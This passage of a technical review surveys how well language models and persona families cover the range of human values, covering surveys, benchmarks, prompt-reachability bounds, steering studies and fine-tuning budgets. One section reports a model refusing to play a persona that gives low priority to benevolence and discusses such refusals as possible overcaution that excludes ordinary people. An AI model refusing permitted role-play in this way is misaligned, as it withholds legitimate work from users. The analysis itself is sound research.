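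Although these dimensions separate whole societies on the World Values Survey, people's positions on everyday chatbot requests varied widely within every country and had much the same distribution from one country to the next. A family with one persona per country would therefore miss most of the variety in these positions.

The team gave the same prompts to 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, let them reply freely, and ran each model 20 times. GPT-4o judged whether each reply leaned further towards one pole than the balanced reply that people had seen. Its judgements were correct for 80–91% of the hand-labelled replies, depending on the language and dimension. In English, almost all average scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quarter of the map. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards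 traditional and survival values.

Zhang and colleagues report that the English replies align with only 41% of human preferences. They took the lowest model score on each axis and counted everybody at or above both minimums. This rule is generous because it can count people who are far from every model. If two models score (0.9, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.9), both minimums are 0.6, so a person at (0.6, 0.6) counts as aligned despite being 0.3 away from each model. A person far beyond every model in the secular direction can count too. Requiring a model close to each person, as the coverage formula does, could lower the figure, and could raise it only if the tolerance were large enough to include people below the minimums.

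The main analysis leaves out every case where the participant picked Llama's default reply, which works in the opposite direction. Participants picked the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers had good reason to exclude these cases, because the default usually leaned secular-rational or towards self-expression, giving those poles two replies in the set and their opposites only one. Still, 61% is high with four replies on offer, and suggests that many Americans were content with what a model writes by default. People may also have picked the default for its style, since Llama hadn't been asked to express a particular outlook in it.

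Leaving out picks of the default reply also makes each person's score noisier. An American participant saw around 14 reply sets on the two dimensions. If they picked the default 61% of the time, five or six picks remain, or about three per dimension. People choosing at random among the other three replies would then get scores centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.24. The real scores also had a single peak near 0.5, so some of the apparent variety could be noise. Comparing each person's average on half of the prompts with their average on the other half would show how much of the variety is stable.

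So the evidence that the models bunch together is stronger than the evidence for the 41% figure. The bunching fits Zhang, Chen and colleagues' finding, in a different value space, that models' default answers lie far from most people. Developers have since replaced many of the 21 models, so the percentage may also be out of date.

### The candidate-set problem

For most datasets of human preferences, developers sample a few replies to each prompt from one or more models and ask people to choose, rather than hand-picking contrasting replies. If the models almost never write a traditional reply, people almost never get to choose one, and nobody can tell from the data who would have wanted it. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to somebody who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. Recruiting more varied people doesn't solve this candidate-set problem, and neither does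 drawing replies from more models if they all lean the same way, as they do in PRISM.

Only 15% of the sampled sets of four replies contained a traditional one. If every reply had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, because $1-0.96^4\approx0.15$. At that rate, a set would need about 23 replies to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, which is more than people would want to read for one message.

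Zhang and colleagues' remedy is the single prompt mentioned earlier, which has the model write four contrasting candidates together. Since the model can see the replies it has already written, one secular reply makes another less likely. Statisticians would call the replies negatively correlated. Besides raising the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%, the prompt raised the share with a survival reply from 30% to 53%, without naming either value. (Fine-tuning on contrasting sets also moved models towards a requested value more effectively than fine-tuning on ordinary ones.)

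Even after the remedy, 40% of the sets had no traditional reply and 47% had no survival reply. What counts as diverse also depends on the model, so a value rarely expressed in its output may still be missing from all four replies. Zhang and colleagues concede that their evidence for the remedy is weaker than their evidence for the problem, because they measured the improvement on only two dimensions. It would be sensible to also ask people who like none of the replies to write their own, as they did in their pilot.

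They used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. These people were not among the 15,000 surveyed. In the opening turn of each conversation, participants chose among three contrasting replies and one default. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts, so their preferences can be compared directly, but ten is too few to find rare views. The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which makes the dataset better suited to estimating one person's preferences.

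### Measuring which viewpoints a reply leaves out

The researchers chose the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and people may disagree about things those dimensions don't cover. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the viewpoints from its participants. Its benchmark, OvertonBench, is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society regards as acceptable.

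The benchmark uses responses from 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. It has 60 questions, 15 on political issues such as gun control and 45 from PRISM on subjects like religion, family and work. Each participant answered three. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their own view and rated how well replies from eight models represented it, from 1 ("Not at all represented") to 5 ("Fully represented"). They also voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other people.

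An algorithm then grouped participants who had voted similarly, using a method adapted from Polis, a platform for large public discussions. The algorithm compares two people only on statements both have voted on, and it sets the number of groups separately for each question. A model's reply covers a group if the group's average rating of the reply is at least 4. The model's score for a question is the share of groups covered, and its overall score is the average over all 60 questions.

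Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42 and averaged 0.39. DeepSeek V3 scored highest and Gemma 3 27B lowest. A reply that covered only one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17, so the models covered more than one viewpoint but left out well over half.

The more relevant number for a persona family is 0.687, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues got by counting a viewpoint as covered if *any* of the eight models reached an average of 4 with that group. Pooling the models this way treats them as eight personas, since a family also needs only one suitable persona to cover each person.

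If each of the eight models had independently had a 0.39 chance of covering a viewpoint, together they would have covered $1-0.61^8\approx98\%$ of viewpoints. They actually covered 69%, about what two or three independent models would cover. The models mostly represent the same viewpoints, so adding another of this kind would probably help little. However, nobody had asked them to differ, and personas designed to take different positions might cover much more.

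The analogy has other limits. The eight models came from several developers, whereas a persona family has one starting model. The pooled score also lets each group use a different model for each question, but a user who settled on one persona would have to accept its answers on gun control, religion and child-rearing. A real family could therefore score lower than its pooled figure. Taking the best of eight noisy averages can also raise the score by chance, especially for small groups.

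Many of the groups were very small. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm found an average of 9.6 groups on the political questions and 7.1 on the others, or about six to nine people per group. On diversity programmes in workplaces and schools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.25 for covering one viewpoint out of four, but only one respondent (1.7%) held that viewpoint. A sample of 60 people also has a 55% chance of missing a view held by 1% of the population.

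The paper supports its groupings with the finding that people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and only 49% of those from outside it. This is encouraging but partly circular, because the algorithm formed the groups from the same votes. The researchers also seeded each of the 45 PRISM questions with eight statements written by a language model, so that early voters had something to vote on. This brings back a little of the candidate-set problem, because not all the statements came from participants.

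The scores also depend on the threshold of 4. By the paper's formal definition, a reply covers a viewpoint if most of the people who hold it feel represented, but the benchmark applies the threshold to their average rating. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, most of them feel fully represented, but the viewpoint counts as missed because the average is 3.8. Lowering the threshold to as little as 3.6 left the top three models unchanged, which supports the ranking. But this doesn't show how many viewpoints the models really cover, because a lower threshold can only raise the scores.

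Collecting new ratings for every model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them from each person's statement and ratings of other replies. The predictions put models in nearly the same order as people's ratings did. For individual ratings, they were off by an average of 0.66 points, hardly better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings. On the political questions, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.33, compared with 0.23 from people's ratings. An automated judge like this can help choose promising personas for a human study, but its scores shouldn't be treated as measurements of coverage.

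*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces PluralEval, which uses existing discussions instead of surveys, in this case about 1,200 Reddit threads. A pipeline splits the comments into single opinions and groups similar ones into viewpoints, and a language model then judges whether a reply expresses each viewpoint. This is inexpensive and captures arguments that people made without prompting. But Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and a peer reviewer noted the lack of evidence that people would see higher-scoring replies as more pluralistic. Human raters who checked 100 of the matches agreed with the judge 80% of the time. Most of the errors came from the judge accepting an opinion that was on the same topic but subtly different, which inflates measured coverage.

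Their main finding was that the models left out more of the opposing views when users revealed their own belief. Default replies measured with a neutral prompt may therefore cover more of the opposing views than the replies users see after saying what they think.

### Which people and which views count

All these figures depend on whose views the researchers set out to represent. The survey of 15,000 people was designed to match national populations. Community Alignment's sample was designed to match people who already use generative AI, which is a reasonable target for a company serving its customers. But people who tried a chatbot, disliked its outlook and gave up are no longer users, so measuring coverage among users alone can miss the people whom current models serve worst.

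Recruitment also falls short of its targets. The PRISM participants were English-speaking online workers, and despite efforts to balance the regions, they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. In Community Alignment, many people over 55 needed live video calls to use the software, 69% of the Indian participants were men, and everyone had to know some English. Zhang and colleagues therefore selected subsets that roughly match each country on age, gender and ethnicity, but they warn that these aren't fully representative because education remains unbalanced. Weighting can partly correct such gaps by counting each member of an underrepresented group more heavily, but it can't recover the opinions of people who never took part, and it makes a few respondents represent many people.

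Choosing how to weight participants is also a decision about fairness. A simple average over the 15,000 survey participants gives Italy as much influence as India, which has more than twenty times as many people. Weighting by population would make the result mostly about India. Neither method is wrong, but they measure different things, and reporting each country separately avoids having to choose.

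Viewpoints can also be weighted equally or by how many people hold them. On gun control, OvertonBench found six viewpoints, and the model o4-mini covered two of them, held by about 61% and 5% of participants. None of the other seven models covered any. With equal weights, o4-mini scores $2/6\approx0.33$. Weighted by the number of people, it scores about 0.66. Equal weights protect small groups, but as Wu and Bodhwani point out, they are sensitive to how the boundaries between groups are drawn. If the algorithm had split the 61% into two similar groups and the model had covered both, its equal-weight score would have risen to $3/7\approx0.43$, even though no participant's views had changed. Weighting by people avoids this problem, but a model can then miss small groups and lose little of its score. Reporting both scores, along with the coverage of each group, is better than reporting either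 alone. Voting theory addresses how many personas each group should get in a small set.

Developers may also decline to serve some views. Zhang and colleagues say they don't recommend steering models towards every preference. Popularity is a poor guide to where the limits should be, because many people may believe a dangerous medical falsehood and a rare religious practice may harm nobody. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues define a reasonable answer in a way that would admit a view with significant public support even when the evidence is against it, so a developer who adopts their definition still needs a separate rule about harm.

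A developer can raise its coverage score just by declaring the people it fails to serve unreasonable. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people have a suitable persona, and 100 of the other 300 want replies that the developer refuses to provide. Coverage is 70% of everyone, or 78% of the 900 people the developer intends to serve. If the developer publishes both figures, with a list of the refused views written before anyone computed the scores, readers can judge whether the exclusions are fair.

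It also helps to exclude requests rather than the people who make them. A man who wants a chatbot to insult immigrants may also want religious comfort after a death. A developer can refuse the first request and still count him when measuring whether any persona meets the second.

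## Estimating what prompting can reach

A survey shows where people stand in the value space. Trying prompts is the easiest way to find out which of those positions a persona can occupy, since it needs no training. The reachable set contains only the positions that the allowed prompts can produce, so a study has to say which prompts it allows, for example "any description of a person in up to 200 words".

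### Why a search gives only a lower bound

Nobody can try every allowed prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts. One prompt that reaches a position proves that it is reachable, but even a thousand failed prompts are much weaker evidence that it is unreachable, because the next one might succeed. The positions a search finds are therefore a lower bound on the reachable set.

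This way of thinking comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) defined the reachable set for language models and tested it on single tokens. They credit Soatto and colleagues with an earlier analysis, which covered only meaningful sentences. They used an algorithm to search for up to ten tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make the model continue with a chosen token. Across three models, the algorithm could force the actual next token at least 97% of the time, and the 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. With four tokens or fewer, it made some of the least likely continuations the most likely.

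So a position that a model almost never takes by default may still be easy to reach. But forcing one token is much easier than producing a character with stable values, and the algorithm could use gibberish prompts. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper bound on what prompts can reach, but only for a single self-attention head, which is one small component of a model. Researchers have to rely on search to find which values prompts can produce in a whole model.

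### Sampling prompts at random

Cheng and colleagues, whose definition of the reachable set appeared earlier, show how to get some information from the misses too. Their method, GenCtrl, has four steps.

1. Fix a readout map, a rule that turns the model's output into a measurement. In their experiments this was, for example, the length of a string or a classifier's score for formality. For a persona, it is the questionnaire together with its scoring, so a different questionnaire gives a different reachable set.
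2. Divide the range of measurements into $N$ cells. Text comes in discrete pieces, so the attainable scores are separate points, and asking for an exact score of 0.333 makes little sense. Each cell is as wide as the error the researcher will tolerate.
3. Choose a threshold $p$, and ignore any cell that a random prompt reaches with probability below $p$.
4. Draw $m$ prompts independently from a stated distribution and record which cells they hit.

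If

$$m\ge\max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the prompts have hit every cell whose probability is $p$ or more.

As with rare groups in a survey, the probability that all $m$ prompts miss such a cell is at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such cells, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the fraction in the formula. The other term is $N$ because hitting $N$ separate cells takes at least $N$ prompts. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a closed model that outsiders can only query.

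Suppose a study places personas on two scales with five levels each, which makes a 5 by 5 grid. With $N=25$, $p=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$,

$$\frac{\log(0.05/25)}{\log(0.99)}\approx618.3,$$

so the study needs 619 prompts. Each prompt produces a whole persona, which has to complete the questionnaire, preferably several times to average out the randomness in its answers. With 20 questions and five repeats, that makes 61,900 answers. This is affordable for most models.

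Cheng and colleagues checked the formula on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, by scoring the formality of 10,000 replies and treating the result as the truth. The formula gave a sample size of 104. Over 200 repetitions, 104 samples met the guaranteed 95% success rate, but about 40 would have been enough. The formula gave a larger number than necessary because it has to hold for any distribution.

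### What "unreachable" means

Suppose the 619 prompts leave six of the 25 cells empty. The theorem implies that if prompts drawn in this way landed in one of those cells at least 1% of the time, at least one of the 619 would probably have done so. This doesn't show that the model can't produce those six positions. A cell that one prompt in a thousand reaches has a 54% chance of staying empty. If all the prompts were job titles, adding a sentence about religion to each one might fill several of the six. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't carry over to a new distribution of prompts or a new readout map.

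They illustrate the method with a model whose toxicity scores never fall between 0.07 and 0.5, and conclude that the range from 0 to 0.4 isn't fully reachable. For eight cells, $p=0.001$ and $\delta=0.05$, they give the required sample size as 2,204, but their formula gives 5,073. The discrepancy seems to come from a logarithm error. With only 2,204 samples, the bound on the chance of missing a qualifying cell is 88%, not 5%.

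Fine grids create a bigger problem. The probabilities of all the cells add up to 1, so at most $1/p$ cells can have a probability of $p$ or more, which is 100 cells when $p=0.01$. A 5 by 5 grid is well under this limit, but the ten-scale grid described earlier has 9,765,625 cells, and at least 9,765,525 of them fall below the threshold whatever the model does. The study has not assessed those cells, so it should not count them as unreachable. If $p$ were low enough for every cell to qualify, the study would need about 186 million prompts.

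Using the sampled people instead of a grid avoids this problem too. Each person gets a neighbourhood as wide as the coverage tolerance, and the study checks whether any persona lands in it. Neighbourhoods can overlap, so one persona may land in dozens of them, and the limit of $1/p$ no longer applies. The same proof works, without the requirement that $m$ be at least $N$. For 1,000 people, $p=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the study needs 986 prompts, regardless of how many scales the value space has. But with more scales, a random prompt is less likely to produce a persona near any given person, so more people will fall below the threshold.

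### How the method worked on small models

Cheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with three or four billion parameters: SmolLM3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They asked each model for a story at a given formality level from 0 to 1, told it after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too informal, and allowed five turns. A level counted as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90% of conversation openings.

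Given a bare request, none of the models could reach the whole range, and all of them leaned formal. With five example stories in the prompt, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 reached every level by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 still didn't. Testing only bare requests would have made it look as if Qwen3 and Gemma 3 couldn't reach the whole range either.

Success on one task said little about the next. Asked for sentences with a given average word length, Gemma 3 could be controlled over 61% of the range, SmolLM3 over 18% and Qwen3 over 7%. Qwen3 often fell back on stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." These percentages may be too low, because the method keeps only the levels that *every* sampled opening reaches. Their settings call for at least 57 openings, and a level that is reachable from 95% of openings has only about a 5% chance of surviving all 57. (The paper states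 that the method never drops a level it should keep, which doesn't seem right.)

Calibration was a separate problem. When the researchers asked Qwen3 for 96% formality, it wrote five replies that all scored above 99%, and the last repeated the second word for word. Even a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, given no examples, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing at random. Poor calibration matters less for a persona family than for a control that users set themselves, because a developer can measure where each persona ended up and keep the useful ones, even if they missed their targets.

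### Directed search

With random sampling, most prompts produce positions that have already been found. A directed search uses earlier results to choose what to try next. It usually reaches more positions, but its prompts are no longer independent draws from one distribution, so the theorem doesn't apply and can't give a probability for an empty cell.

Paglieri and colleagues ran an unusually large search of this kind. They searched over persona generators, their term for programs that write personas, rather than over individual prompts.

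1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 questionnaires from short descriptions of subjects as varied as village life in rural Japan and chivalry at Camelot. Each had two or three scales, with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers used 30 to guide the search, 10 for validation and 10 for the final test.
2. For each questionnaire, a generator received the subject and the names of the scales and wrote 25 personas. It first sketched all of them in sequence, deciding where each would stand on the scales, and then expanded each sketch into a full description.
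3. Gemma 3 27B played each persona and answered the questions. The software reset its memory after every question so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.
4. The average answers gave each persona a position, and six measures of diversity scored the 25 positions.
5. AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system, had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the generators' code and kept the versions that scored best. This ran for 500 rounds, took about three days and used 25 million calls to Gemma.

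Besides the four measures of diversity described earlier, they used the smallest distance between any two personas and the divergence from an evenly spread set. A single measure would be easy to exploit. For example, a few extreme personas can enclose a large volume while leaving the middle empty.

Coverage is the share of random points in the questionnaire space that lie close to at least one persona. The researchers chose the cutoff for "close" so that 25 evenly spread points would cover 99% of the space. On the test questionnaires, the best generator covered 82%. Personas drawn from Nemotron, a dataset matched to US demographics, covered 73%, and a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote when asked for maximum diversity covered 65%. Personas made by giving the model only a name covered 44%.

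These percentages are comparable only between families of the same size. When the best generator wrote 100 personas instead of 25, the volume they enclosed nearly doubled, from 0.36 to 0.68, but coverage fell to 59% because the definition of "close" became stricter.

The starting model also affected the volume that the personas enclosed. With Qwen 3.5 27B instead of Gemma, the same generator code produced 25 personas that enclosed a volume of 0.61 but covered about the same share of the space as Gemma's. Running one generator with several models is therefore a convenient way to compare their reach.

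Paglieri and colleagues also compared 100 personas from each source with 1,000 people who had taken the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire. None of the figures above involves real people.

| Source of the personas | Personas within the human range | Share of the human range covered |
|---|---|---|
| Best evolved generator | 98.0% | 62.9% |
| Generator written by Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 54.1% |
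| Nemotron dataset | 100% | 51.5% |
| Generator that invents formative memories | 100% | 44.0% |
| Names only | 100% | 28.1% |

The last row shows why the in-support rate has to be read alongside coverage. All the name-only personas resembled some real person, but together they missed nearly three-quarters of the human range. The search more than doubled coverage, but two in a hundred of its personas were implausible.

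The 62.9% is a lower bound on what prompting can reach, since it comes from 100 personas and one program. It also measures personality rather than values, and it may be easier to prompt a model to play an introvert than to play someone who rejects equality. The paper gives no error bars. The researchers never used the human answers in the search, but the Big Five Inventory was one of four examples they showed Gemini before it wrote the 50 questionnaires, so the test was not entirely new.

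Another concern is that the generators have access to the questionnaire's scales in advance and write scores into the personas. One persona's description includes the sentence "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91". The model needs little more than that number to answer questions about whether artificial general intelligence is a threat. Such answers are evidence of reach on the questionnaire, but weak evidence that the persona holds the corresponding values. The researchers also staged arguments after a car crash. Personas from the simpler methods stayed polite even when the other driver had badly damaged their car, while the evolved ones ranged from soothing to furious, which is some evidence that the differences extend beyond the questionnaire.

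Directed search can also produce false hits. If a persona's true position is three standard errors outside a cell, noise will put its measured position inside about once in 740 measurements. A search that scores thousands of such personas and keeps the best will collect several false hits. The remedy is to measure every apparent hit again, with new answers and preferably new questions, before marking its cell as reached.

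Random and directed search work well together. A study can start with random prompts to show what ordinary prompting reaches, then search the neighbourhoods of people whom no persona has reached. It can also freeze the best generator at the end and draw fresh samples from it, so that the theorem applies again. A population of 25 then counts as one draw, because the generator writes the 25 members to differ from one another.

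### How far a model moves from its default

Some studies of steerability ask how far a prompt moves a model instead of mapping where it can go. Raw scores are misleading here, because a model that scores high on agreeableness after a prompt may have been just as agreeable before it. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, proposed an early correction. They gave a model up to $k$ statements as principles, such as "I like pushing people around", and then asked yes-or-no questions about other statements on the same trait. Their index for steering upwards is

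$$\gamma_k^+=\frac{W(P,P^+)-W(P_k,P^+)}{W(P^+,P^-)},$$

where $P$ is the default distribution of scores, $P_k$ is the distribution after $k$ statements, and $P^+$ and $P^-$ are what the model would get if it always answered in the positive or the negative direction. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

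When every score is a single number between 0 and 1, the index is the steered score minus the default score. Two made-up models illustrate what the index measures.

| | Default | After steering upwards | Index | Share of the available room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 50% |

Model B has the higher index, but only model A reaches the top of the scale. The index measures how strongly a model responds to prompts, while coverage depends on the score it ends up with. A study should therefore publish the default and steered scores along with any index.

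Miehling and colleagues found that prompting steered models further downwards than upwards. A single statement moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 upwards and 0.56 downwards, perhaps partly because the defaults were already near the maximum. Adding more statements usually helped, but not always. The six models they tested are long out of date, but the asymmetry has recurred since.

The method handles only one trait at a time, but a model that can reach both extremes of two traits may still be unable to reach all four combinations of those extremes. Miehling and colleagues cite a study by Liu, Diab and Fried, which found that models were harder to steer towards personas with statistically unlikely combinations of traits. A persona family is therefore most likely to miss real people with unusual combinations.

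### Steering ten models on 32 values

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, and theirs was about values. The 32 values were twelve from Schwartz's theory (the ten described earlier, plus humility and "face", or public image), six moral foundations, seven duties and seven kinds of rights. The researchers told each model that it was a person who strongly valued, slightly valued, slightly rejected or strongly rejected one of these, and asked it questions from a set of 500, such as whether to give up a luxury to donate to charity.

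An LLM judge, Gemma 3 27B, scored each answer by ranking it among five reference texts with known scores. It did this three times, using different reference texts each time. A statistical model then converted the ranks into a score from −10 (opposes the value) to 10 (supports it). The team chose ranking because direct ratings were unstable. Different judges disagreed in 48% of cases about whether a text supported or opposed a value when rating directly, compared with 29% when ranking. In a separate check, people who compared pairs of texts agreed with the scores 85% of the time.

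| Response to steering | Models |
|---|---|
| Strong | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GLM-4 32B, Grok 4 |
| Moderate | GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral Small 3.1, Qwen3 32B |
| Weak | Claude Sonnet 4, Phi-4 |

Most of the difference between the groups came from requests to reject a value. The strongly steerable models moved far in both directions, even on benevolence and universalism, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 stayed close to their defaults on those two values when told to reject them. Gemma 3's place in the top group is less certain because it judged its own answers as well as the other models'. Models released since then may behave differently.

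The values also differed in how far prompts could move them. Prompts could make most models more hedonistic but not less. Security scored so high by default that prompts could mostly only lower it. Conformity hardly moved in either direction, but this was partly because of how the prompt was worded. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues asked models to reject conformity's two components, following rules and not upsetting others. The average score fell to −1.7, compared with 4.7 when the prompt asked them to reject conformity itself.

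Combinations were harder than single values. Similar values, such as benevolence and universalism, moved together roughly as requested. When the request was to reject two opposed values at once, such as conformity and hedonism, one often fell sharply while the other barely moved. With five values in one prompt, the one marked "strongly values" dominated the answer, and those marked for rejection mostly drifted towards neutral. A persona that matches a real person needs about ten priorities in the right order, including low ones, so the results for single values probably overstate how much of the human range these prompts would cover. (Steering one value can also change others that nobody asked to change.)

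### Positions a model can't produce and positions it declines to produce

Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 look similar in those results, but Kim and colleagues also found that they refused at different rates. On benevolence and universalism, Claude's refusal rate exceeded other models' by more than 20%, while Phi-4's was among the lowest. When asked the charity question as someone who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, Claude said it wasn't comfortable with the role. Phi-4 suggested splitting the money between the charity and the luxury, much as an ordinary assistant might, and Grok 4 chose the luxury.

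Claude declined to take the position, whereas Phi-4 tried and failed. Phi-4 may be unable to hold such a character, or its training may have taught it to soften selfish answers without refusing outright. The transcript doesn't show which. Qwen3 gave the money away and explained that this would go against the interests of the people it cared about. That arguably fits the role, but a judge looking for benevolence could easily score it as kindness.

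Refusals can distort a persona's measured position. Suppose a model scores 6 on benevolence by default, and a persona scores −6 when it answers in character but refuses half the time. If the refusals explain why loved ones matter, a judge might score them 6 as well. The persona's average would then be 0, and it might be counted as covering a person with moderate values even though none of its answers expresses them. Researchers should therefore label refusals before scoring, compute the position from the remaining answers, and publish the refusal rate beside it. They should also list the questions the model refused, since a persona that answers only the easy ones may look milder than it would if it answered them all.

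Two further tests help to distinguish refusal from inability. One is to ask the model to *predict* how a person with the given values would answer, without playing that person. If its predictions match the answers of real people at that position, the model has the necessary knowledge, and something else is stopping the persona. The other is to change the framing, for example by setting the scene in a novel or replacing a label with five sample answers. If the refusals stop and the persona's answers reach the position, the earlier failure was a refusal. If the model complies every time but its answers still miss the position, inability becomes more likely, though prompting alone can never prove it. Even after 100 failures in 100 independent attempts, up to 3% of such prompts might succeed, at 95% confidence.

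A map of what prompting reaches can use four labels.

| Label | When to use it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | A persona landed there and did so again on fresh questions | The prompt, the position and the refusal rate |
| Declined | The model refused the role or stepped out of it | The refusal rate, the questions it refused and the framings tried |
| Attempted and missed | The model played the role but its answers landed elsewhere | The nearest position reached, and the number and kinds of prompts |
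| Not assessed | Too few prompts had a realistic chance of landing there | The threshold $p$, the prompt distribution and the sample size |

Sometimes the developer intends a refusal, and then the position belongs on the published list of views the developer won't serve. But the refusals here concerned giving low priority to benevolence or universalism, and many law-abiding people put their own success ahead of the welfare of strangers. A safety rule aimed at cruelty can exclude these people as a side effect.

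The reason for a gap determines what the developer does next, though it makes no immediate difference to users, who lack a suitable persona either way. Suppose that 640 of 1,000 people have a suitable persona. Of the other 360, 90 are near positions the model declined, 150 are near positions it attempted and missed, and 120 are in regions the search never properly assessed. The developer would review the refusal policy for the first group, try better prompts or fine-tuning for the second, and search more for the third before attributing the gap to the model.

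## Estimating what fine-tuning can reach

Fine-tuning may reach some of the positions that prompting fails to reach. But training can teach a model almost any pattern of answers, so we learn little just from knowing that fine-tuning can reach a position. A developer could fill in Schwartz's 21 portraits as one woman would and train the model on a few hundred copies of the form. The persona would then match her measured position, but it might still reply to the grieving user just as the starting model does.

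### Fixing a budget

Researchers can rule out such cases by setting a budget before training. The budget should fix the data, the training method, the number of parameters that may change, and how much ability a persona may lose.

The training data must exclude the questions used to measure a persona's position. It must also exclude the answers of people in the human reference sample, because a developer could otherwise train one persona to match each person and report full coverage. For the same reason, the study should limit the number of personas and training runs.

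Many researchers limit how many parameters they train by using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Most of a model's parameters are in large grids of numbers. For a grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA of rank $r$ trains one grid of size $4{,}096\times r$ and another of size $r\times4{,}096$, and adds their product to the original. With $r=4$, LoRA trains 32,768 numbers, about 0.2% of the 16.8 million in the original grid.

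The limit on lost ability matters because a persona that shares a user's values but can no longer do arithmetic isn't much use. A study might allow a drop of up to one point on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and set a similar limit on any drop in how often the model refuses harmful requests.

The study can then report coverage for each budget, counting only the personas a developer makes within that budget. Here is a made-up result for 1,000 people, with the same number of personas in every row.

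| Budget per persona | People covered, on new questions | Drop on ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 640 | 0 |
| 300 examples, LoRA | 630 | 0.2 points |
| 3,000 examples, LoRA | 740 | 0.5 points |
| 3,000 examples, all parameters | 750 | 4 points |
| 30,000 examples, all parameters | 790 | 9 points |

If ability may drop by at most one point, this family covers 74% of people. Raising coverage to 79% would mean losing nine points of ability and using ten times as much data. A larger budget never lowers the coverage a developer could reach, because the developer doesn't have to use all of it. But the measured coverage comes from one training recipe and can fall, as it does here at 300 examples.

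### How much survey data it takes

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured a real curve of this kind, though for diversity rather than coverage. They used LoRA to train four small models on answers from two American surveys and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose an answer as a member of it. The researchers then computed

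$$R=\frac{\text{chance that two of the model's answers match}}{\text{chance that two people's answers match}}.$$

A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people do. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median stayed within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Smaller datasets sometimes moved the ratio further from 1, so testing only one of them could wrongly suggest that fine-tuning narrows a model's answers. For example, Qwen3.5-2B started closest to 1, but its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before returning to near 1 with more data.

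A model can have a ratio of 1 and still get people's answers wrong. If 70% of a group says yes and the model says yes 30% of the time, the chance that two answers match is $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$ within each, even though the model usually says no. But a model that predicts people's answers well must have about the right diversity. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the two chances differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse the model predicts people's answers than their true frequencies would. A divergence of 0.01 therefore guarantees a gap of at most 0.1.

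A stricter test uses questions and groups that were absent from training. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 examples, each pairing a group with its answers. This cut the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, and predictions also improved for new surveys and new groups.

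Both studies target groups, but a persona has to match an individual. A model can match a group by answering at random in the right proportions without behaving like any of its members.

Sorensen and colleagues designed their Spectrum Tuning method for individuals. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by many examples from one source, often one person's answers, in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the earlier ones. Developers do this training once and can then make each persona by putting a person's answers in the prompt.

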